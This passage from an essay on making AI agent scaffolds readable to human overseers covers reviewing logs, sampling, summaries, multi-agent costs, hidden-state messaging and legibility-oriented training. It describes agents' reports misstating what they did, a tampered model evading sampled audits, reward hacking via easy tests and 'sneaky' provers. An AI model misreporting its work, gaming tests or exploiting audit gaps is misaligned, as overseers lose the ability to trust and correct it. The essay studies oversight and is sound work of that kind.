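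|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer (seconds) | 233 | 221 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they missed just as many and were more confident in their judgment when they missed one. The estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The range for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the range for the effect on misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also redo the task in their own browser, and several said they wouldn't bother in everyday life, so real reviewers may do worse.

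None of these studies used a decomposed system like the trial reviewer, since Magentic-UI plans its own steps. The closest evidence is Ought's experiment with film reviews, but its judges read arguments written by people. No one has tested how well people find errors in the record of a real scaffold, so the agency would have to test this itself.

### Reading a sample

The agency can read a random sample instead of the whole record. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 extraction answers are wrong, a reader has to check 2,995 answers and find no errors. This is the same calculation that gave 299 reviews for a rate of 1 in 100. At three minutes each, the checks take 150 hours. If she finds one error, she has to check about 4,700 answers in total without finding another.

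The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. One badly written report may cause five wrong answers, so she should take only one answer from each report, which spreads the sample over 15 reviews. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she reads. Participants in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the agency's reader were no better, 2,995 answers in which she found no errors would support a claim of about 1 in 540.

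Such a sample can't rule out a rare fault that matters, even if the reader makes no mistakes. If MAKER had made a single wrong move, a reader who checked 3,000 moves at random would have had a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

Deliberate faults are harder still to detect, because whoever causes them can decide when they occur. Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it exaggerates the effect of one sponsor's drugs, and that this sponsor wrote 1 in 5,000 of the reports the agency has processed. There is a 55 per cent chance that a sample of 2,995 reports contains none of them. The agency would then have a clean sample, but its next review might cover one of that sponsor's drugs and be wrong in every row. Sampling measures how often a system errs on past inputs, and a deliberate fault may depend on an input the system has not yet received.

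### Flags and summaries

A reader can also concentrate on the steps that a checker has flagged. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cells are wrong, and the checker flags 90 per cent of the wrong cells and 5 per cent of the right ones. She then reads about 93 cells, 45 of them wrong, in under five hours. The five wrong cells she misses are the ones that looked most normal. Flags save the most time when errors are common. If only five cells were wrong, about 50 of the 54 flags would be false alarms, and a reader who has dismissed 30 in a row may stop looking closely at the rest.

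Summaries save even more time, but someone has to choose what they include. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The sessions with any recorded activity averaged about 65 actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The agent's closing message mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model asked to reconstruct the types and numbers of actions from that message alone recovered about a fifth of them.

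A useful summary has to leave things out, so these figures alone aren't alarming, but two other results are more troubling. The messages covered just as little in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that didn't, so a reader can't tell from a summary's low coverage that a session went wrong. And the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Someone who reads only the summary is therefore most likely to be misled when the work went differently from what she expected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract the plans, and in a sample they checked by hand, about 81 per cent of the extracted steps were genuine.

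The trial reviewer's developers can avoid this problem by having ordinary code write the summary, listing how many cells are blank, how many reports gave blood pressure at more than one week, and how many quality grades changed when the call ran twice. This summary would not drift towards a plan, but it would include only what the developers thought to count. The list of assumptions that participants in the design studies valued would be harder to produce this way, because only a model could detect, for instance, that it had taken "standard care" to mean a placebo.

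### AI readers

An AI reader can read 200,000 words in minutes. But to rely on its verdict, the agency needs a reason to trust another opaque component, and a reader from the same family as the model that wrote the text is likely to misread the same passages as that model.

Recent tests give little reason to trust such a verdict yet. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. They asked eight current models to identify the decision that needed checking, and cite the evidence for it, from the part that remained. Depending on the model, 34 to 55 per cent of the answers cited at least one of the right passages. Averaged over three of the models, the figure was 67 per cent for the shortest third of the sessions and 42 per cent for the longest third, which typically had about 86,000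 tokens. The trial reviewer's answers alone would come to roughly 270,000 tokens. A user's objection is an imperfect standard, because a model may point to a different decision that also deserved attention, but that does not easily explain the decline with length.

The scores improved to between 37 and 61 per cent when ordinary code first grouped the record, linking each request to the resulting actions and the agent's reply. A scaffold's record is already ordered this way, which should help both AI and human readers.

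AI readers can also accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the agents' claims about their own work were true, and checked 99 of its judgments by hand. The model accepted 66 of these claims, including 37 that the human coder rejected. The coder accepted 36 in total. Because of this disagreement, the researchers drew no conclusions from the measure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 per cent of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88 per cent of those cases, or about 63 per cent of the failed runs, no agent acted on it. The researchers knew these runs had failed, so contradictions were easier for them to spot than for someone reading during the run. They also examined 44 runs in which a checking agent had approved something wrong. The mistakes included 16 bad decisions,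 16 fabrications and six garbled handovers between agents. A checker would have needed different methods to catch them, such as tracing a claim to its source in one run and comparing the task with the user's request in another.

The agency can therefore ask a model one narrow question per call, such as whether the quoted sentence refers to the drug group or the comparison group, and require it to point to the words that settle the answer. It shouldn't ask one model whether the whole record looks right. A person can check a reported fault in a minute. If the model reports no fault, the person has nothing to check, and the agency has to rely on how many known faults the model missed on the same question in tests. So AI readers are much better at finding reasons to distrust a review than reasons to trust it.

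### A principle of legibility for agents

Governments and companies have begun to ask for more than a log. After a meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on research priorities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. The ninth, legibility, requires that people can see how an agent plans, chooses tools and reasons between steps, "in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users, and affected external parties". The report distinguishes this from auditability, which requires that someone can reconstruct the agent's actions.

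Under this principle, developers should build interfaces that let reviewers understand the agent's decisions, combining plan summaries, records of tool use and signs of rule compliance into a coherent account of each stage. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, should decide which consequential decisions it flags to users as they happen, and how serious a decision must be to be flagged. Where several agents share a task, the report also recommends common conventions for how they explain their actions to each other and to users.

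For the trial reviewer, the developers would have to link each sentence of the conclusion to the rows behind it, and the agency might ask for a flag whenever one trial could reverse the result. The principle fits Sokol and Vogt's argument because it requires an account that people can understand, not merely access. But the guidance includes no test of whether people understand the account. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the display had much of what the principle requires, but participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. The companion report acknowledges, under its principle of human oversight, that people can't approve each action when an agent takes a long series of them.

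### When the step is beyond the reader

Suppose a quality call gives a trial a high grade because the analysis included every patient who enrolled. A reader checks the report and finds that this is true. The investigators had carried forward the last blood pressure reading of each patient who dropped out to the end of the trial. The reader sees nothing wrong with this step, but a statistician would know that it can distort the result, because patients who leave early may have stopped taking the drug and returned to their old blood pressure.

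Sokol and Vogt distinguish between working with what a system shows and drawing on outside knowledge to interpret it. A clerk can check nearly all of the trial reviewer's record without outside knowledge, confirming that a quotation is genuine, that the number matches and that the call received the right report. Checking the quality grades requires outside knowledge. A statistician would need about 33 hours to check 200 grades at ten minutes each, so the agency should spend her time on the grades and leave the copied numbers to code and clerks.

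Zhu and colleagues cite research in which lay people trusted explanations that accurately described the model, while experts trusted explanations that agreed with what they already knew. A statistician who expects small trials to be poor may approve a low grade because she agrees with the stated reason, even if the model did not use it.

On some questions, nobody at the agency will know enough to judge a step. Reading the record can still reveal a missing report, a false quotation or a table that doesn't match the conclusion, but it can't show that the judgement was sound. To test the judgement, the agency needs cases with known answers, like the simulated trials for the final call.

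Developers can also test the people who read the record. They take 20 grades that a panel of specialists has confirmed, replace ten with wrong grades and plausible reasons, and ask the reader to say which of the 20 are right. A reader who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of judging 15 or more correctly. In the safety case, the developers can then name a reader who has passed such a test for each kind of step, and mark the steps that have no such reader.

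## What the design costs in capability

An agency could narrow every call, store every message, enforce every channel and hire qualified readers, and still end up with a system that answers worse than one call to the same model. A readable design can lose capability in four ways:

- It may succeed less often with the same compute. Separate contexts cost Anthropic's model about four points of accuracy in 2023.
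- It may need more compute to succeed equally often. The trial reviewer sends each report to five extraction calls, so at 5,000 words a report the model reads five million words instead of one million.
- Some tasks don't split, and some need a step that the scaffold's rules forbid, which is why designs such as CaMeL completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks.
- Developers who want the parts to keep their meaning can't train the whole system on its final results, so they forgo whatever such training would have gained.

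Splitting a task into smaller steps can also save compute. The compute MAKER needs rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, so the smallest steps use by far the least compute on the Towers of Hanoi.

### Five ways to organise the same models

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when several agents share work that one agent could do. (These are not the Kim and colleagues who compared wrong answers on leaderboards.) The study ran 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five arrangements of agents. In the simplest arrangement, one agent works alone. Independent agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team debate one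 another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members also send one another some direct messages. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. Some entries are calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
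|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |

The largest gain was on financial tasks, where the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of 80.8 per cent. The largest loss was on planning tasks, where the rate fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent, a relative decrease of 70.0 per cent. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

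The logs show why the extremes are so far apart. When a question is about a company, one agent can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combines the findings. A single agent ran out of turns before covering all three in depth. In the planning benchmark, a single agent can craft a block in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could see both at once, and used up its budget on messages about them.

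The trial reviewer's extraction stage is easy to divide, like the financial tasks, because the system can extract the figures from each report without reading the others. The conclusion is harder to divide. A small trial may deserve little weight only because a large one contradicts it, and a model call that receives only one of the two lacks the information to judge that.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

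Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that adding agents makes performance worse once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of tasks. The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But a decentralised team raised the score on office work from 62.9 to 66.4 per cent, even though the single agent was already well above the threshold. A centralised team also did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below the threshold.

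The exact threshold of 45 per cent has weak statistical support. It is a ratio of two regression estimates, one for the effect of adding agents and one for how that effect changes with the single agent's score. The first is 0.040, with an uncertainty range from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero. The second is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for the similarity of configurations on the same benchmark. After this correction, the only remaining finding is that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. An agency should therefore treat the 45 per cent threshold only as a reason to run a comparison.

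The full regression has 20 parameters and explains 37 per cent of the variation in scores that were not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so the detailed measurements of teamwork add very little. The regression is better at ranking the five arrangements, and picks the best one for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 per cent for a version that uses only the model's ability and 20 per cent for a random choice. But these configurations come from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues accept that it is hard to predict success rates on an entirely new kind of task.

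They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how much more often tasks fail. The single agent failed 53.4 per cent of tasks overall, independent agents 63.0 per cent and centralised teams 53.7 per cent, so the failure rates of the two multi-agent designs were only 1.18 and 1.01 times the single agent's. Still, centralised teams, which have a central check, did better than independent agents on five of the six benchmarks, which supports putting checks between the extraction calls and the table.

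The increase in compute is clearer. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as the single agent, but took 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2. Turns also grow faster than the number of agents. The fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. The trial reviewer avoids this growth because its 1,000 extraction calls never exchange messages, so reviewing twice as many reports takes only twice as many calls.

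These results are indirect evidence of how much capability a readable design loses, because the experiment varied teamwork, not readability. The single agent also wrote out its reasoning and actions as text, and its log may have been easier to follow than a debating team's messages. The agents also divided up the work as they went, whereas the trial reviewer's developers fixed its steps in advance. The results show how much dividing a task can help or hurt performance, but an agency would still have to measure the effect of its own division.

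### The same reasoning, passed on as messages

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) includes a sequential system that comes closer to a legible scaffold. A planner divides a question into steps, a separate call works on each step and passes its result on as text, and a last call answers. Tran and Kiela compare this system with a single agent that reasons through the whole question in one chain of thought.

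Their theoretical argument predicts that the single agent should win. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, M the message that a later call receives, and Y the right answer. The message is derived from C, so it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The same conclusion holds for error rates. Someone who has all of C can write the message herself and answer from it alone, as the later call would, so she will be wrong exactly as often as the divided system. The best possible use of C therefore has an error rate no higher than the divided system's, and it may be lower.

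The argument assumes that the model makes perfect use of its context. If a model loses track of a long document, it uses less information than C contains, and a well-chosen message may contain more of what matters. The two hundred reports come to about a million words, so this exception could easily apply to them.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts, and gave every system the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. In the debate system, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers, then a final model call chooses the answer.

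| Maximum reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

According to Tran and Kiela, none of the systems produced useful reasoning at 100 tokens, so the first row is not very informative. From 1,000 tokens on, the sequential system is three to four points behind the single agent, and a tenfold larger budget doesn't close the gap. Debate almost catches up. A chain of written steps may therefore never match the single agent's success, however much compute it is given. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent used far fewer tokens than the teams, so the comparison, if anything, favours the teams.

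Researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions that require four linked facts, both as a single agent and as a sequential system. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential system was right on 72. In the 124 cases, the sequential system had considered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities and drifted away from the question. In 23 of them, it had found the right answer but lost it before the end. In the 72 cases, the sequential system's wider search had usually helped, because the single agent had seldom considered the right answer.

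Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context to test their exception. When they blanked out 70 per cent of the tokens, or replaced them with random ones, the sequential system did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still did better, but by less. The agency's reports are long but not corrupted, so neither result shows which system would do better on them. The agency could test this by giving one call all the reports from a past review, or as many as fit, and comparing the figures with those from separate calls.

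### Whether better models need less structure

If scaffolds mainly make up for what weak models can't do, their advantage should shrink as models improve, and there is some evidence that it does. When Kim and colleagues varied team size, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Zhu and Cai note that equal-compute comparisons also raise doubts about whether some reported gains from teams came from organisation rather than extra compute.

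The penalty for splitting doesn't necessarily grow as models improve. Tran and Kiela ran several versions of Gemini without a token limit, and both designs improved from one version to the next, with the single agent usually slightly ahead. At 1,000 tokens, the sequential system lost 5.7 and 8.7 points on the two sets of questions with a DeepSeek model, but only 1.0 and 1.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested. This suggests that stronger models may lose less when they pass their work on as text, though it is only one comparison, and they warn that Gemini doesn't follow token limits reliably.

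The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so an agency should repeat the comparison with the model it plans to use, and again after each upgrade. Suppose its scaffold gets 88 of 100 conclusions right and one call to the same model gets 80. The scaffold is then worth having for its accuracy alone. If a new model raises the two figures to 91 and 93, the scaffold is more accurate than before but two points behind the single call, and the agency has to decide whether the record justifies that loss.

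### What it costs to write messages in words

Kim and colleagues suspect that communicating in text limits how far the overhead of teamwork can be reduced, since one agent has to put its reasoning into words and the next has to read them. Researchers have begun to measure this overhead by having models exchange internal numerical states instead.

As a transformer reads, it stores some numbers for every token at every layer in a *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which an agent usually does 40 to 80 steps of latent reasoning, using hidden numbers instead of words. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. The system needs no extra training.

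*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models with a small trained network. The network translates the first model's cache, which the second model can't use directly, and merges it into the second's.

| Hidden numbers compared with text | Accuracy | Text between models | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, agents in sequence | 2.8% higher | 70.8% fewer output tokens | 4 times as fast |
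| LatentMAS, specialists and a summariser | 4.6% higher | 83.7% fewer output tokens | 4.3 times as fast |
| Cache-to-Cache, three pairs of models | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | none | 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast |

The savings in text and time are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are smaller than they look. LatentMAS's gain of up to 14.6 per cent is over a single model, and the table gives gains over text as relative increases, not percentage points. In the 24 published comparisons of Qwen models working in sequence, hidden messages beat text by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, but text matched or beat them in six. On medical exam questions, the largest model scored 80.7 per cent with hidden messages and 80.3 with text. The biggest gain, 5.4 points, came on a programming test. All the models were small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

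The Cache-to-Cache results have another complication, because the researchers trained the hidden channel but not the text one. They included some controls that help to separate the two effects. These are the average scores on four sets of multiple-choice questions for a receiving model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| How the small model answered | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 |
| Alone, after training on the same data | 41.5 |
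| With a written analysis from another model | 42.6 |
| With the merged cache of a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| With the merged cache of the other model | 48.0 |

Merging another model's cache beats a written analysis by 5.4 points, but merging the cache of a copy of the same model beats it by 3.8. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the trained connection rather than from knowledge the other model couldn't put into words. A comparison would give a fairer estimate of the capability lost by using text if developers also trained the models to write and read messages. Merging caches also requires a separate network for each pair of models.

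The saving in compute would hardly matter for the trial reviewer. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 270,000 tokens it writes cost $2.70. If hidden messages removed four-fifths of them, the agency would save about $2 per review, and it already needs about 33 hours of a statistician's time to check the grades. A company that runs millions of long agent sessions a day has far more reason to switch to hidden messages, and such companies may decide which channels future models support.

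The effect on accuracy could matter more. A cell in the table contains one number, but the cache from an extraction call would also include information from the rest of the report, such as the fact that only patients who stayed to the end had a reading at week 24. The final call could use this to weigh the trial properly. But the agency would lose two of its best reasons for confidence. A row of the table can carry at most 62 bits into the final call, whereas a cache contains millions of numbers. The unread chain would also get much longer. If three LatentMAS agents each take 40 hidden steps before the fourth writes anything, the chain is 120 passes long. At the example model's depth of 4,920 steps per pass, that is about 590,000 steps.

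Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that turns the hidden reasoning into text for auditing. This helps find bugs, but the next agent works from the hidden numbers, so an assessor would be reading text that no part of the system uses.

### One model, two scores

The way calls to a model are connected can greatly affect its score. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things, when it used the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. A harness is the software around the model that decides what it receives and remembers. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Zhu and Cai argue that a score should be attributed to the model and its harness together, and this is an unusually clear case because the 37-point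 difference comes from the harness alone.

The 37-point difference may not be due only to the opaque state that OpenAI's harness preserves between requests. The harness may also have given Astra a fuller record or a better summary of its earlier attempts, which should raise its score even if the memory were in plain English. Isolating the effect of opacity would require a third run of Astra with the same memory written out as readable text.

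Outsiders also can't tell whether the preserved state is text that OpenAI withholds or hidden numbers. If it is text, OpenAI could let assessors read it without making the model less capable. An assessor who can't find out should assume that it is hidden numbers.

The trial reviewer loses little by avoiding such state, because its developers know in advance what each call needs. An agent that pursued missing data over several weeks, writing to investigators and adjusting its plan to their replies, would need a long memory. A scaffold could keep that memory in a readable file, but the file's designer would have to guess which details would matter later.

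### Training on steps or on results

Developers can also give up some capability during training, by choosing rewards that favor readability. Ought's distinction between process-based and outcome-based systems led to experiments on mathematics, where both the process and the outcome are easy to score.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding only final answers produced about the same share of right answers as rewarding steps, with less labelling. But models rewarded only for answers more often reached a right answer by faulty reasoning. With feedback on steps, the researchers reduced the share of right answers with a reasoning error to 3.4 per cent, from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to score each step of a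 solution and another to score only the result, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at competition problems. The step scorer's picks were right 78.2 per cent of the time, and the result scorer's 72.4 per cent. Supervising the steps improved capability here, but it took about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

The balance shifted when developers began to train models with reinforcement learning on many problems with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to over 70 per cent by rewarding correct answers, without human judgements of its reasoning steps. DeepSeek had also tried scoring steps, and reported that steps are hard to define, that their correctness is hard to judge automatically, and that models learn to exploit the scorer. The reasoning of the model trained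 only on results was often hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to follow but slightly lowered performance.

A scaffold can still get much of this gain, because the agency can buy a model that its provider trained on results. The agency only has to avoid training its own calls together. It can train the final call on correct conclusions, because that call's output is the conclusion and such training amounts to supervising a step. The developers could freeze the earlier calls and train the last one on simulated trials with known answers, and the columns of the table would keep their meaning. They would forgo any change to the extraction and grading calls that helps the last call without making the table more accurate. It is unknown how much such changes would help, and the agency could find out only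 by training a joint version and comparing it with the separately trained one.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can judge

Joint training is also how a system learns tricks that span several steps. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent this (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *MONA*). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's reward for step t includes everything that follows from it:

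r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval of the step, which is a judgement, made at the time, of how useful the step is likely to be:

r(t) + approval(t)

The agent then has no reason to take a step whose only benefit is a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs passed them. With MONA it didn't learn this, because easy tests got no approval and the later reward no longer affected its training on the test-writing step.

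If the developers trained the trial reviewer this way, they would reward an extraction call when an expert approved the figure, whether or not the doctors liked the conclusion. The model would then have no incentive to let the "dropouts" column drift from its stated meaning. How much capability is lost depends on the overseer. If the model found that an odd way of recording dropouts led to better conclusions, and no expert could see why, it would never be rewarded for it. MONA thus gives up good strategies that people don't understand along with the bad ones, and the loss should grow as models become better than their overseers.

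### Rewarding answers that others can check

Developers can also reward a model for making its work easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics. They rewarded a large "helpful" model for right solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The three models trained against one another over several rounds.

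When the researchers rewarded the model only for right answers, people with little time found its solutions increasingly hard to judge. Training with the game made the solutions easier to judge but raised accuracy only about half as much. OpenAI calls this loss the *legibility tax*. If training on right answers alone would raise a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, the game would raise it to about 70. The experiment used simple problems with one right answer, and the loss could be larger or smaller when answers are graded on quality.

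A developer could try to avoid the tax by training one model only to be right and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that others can check. This may work well for proofs, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But the problem of false reasons returns with quality grades, because the second model may not know why the first one chose a grade.

### What a readable component would cost

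Giving up this capability makes the path between model calls readable, but the calls themselves stay opaque. OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could isolate and explain the small set of parts responsible. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

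Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and nobody has yet made one that is large and still easy to explain. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams needed about four times as many turns as a single agent, so a scaffold makes a system partly readable with far less overhead. However, a sparse model could in principle show something a scaffold does not, such as why it chose week 12 over week 24.

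None of the sparse models can read a trial report, so the agency can't replace its extraction calls with one. Where a public registry holds a trial's results in fixed fields, the agency can instead use a short program to copy the number of patients and the blood pressure change at week 24, at almost no cost and with every step open to inspection. But the program can handle only trials whose investigators filled in those fields. If those are also the better-run trials, a review that relied on the program alone would leave out the trials that most need a close reading.
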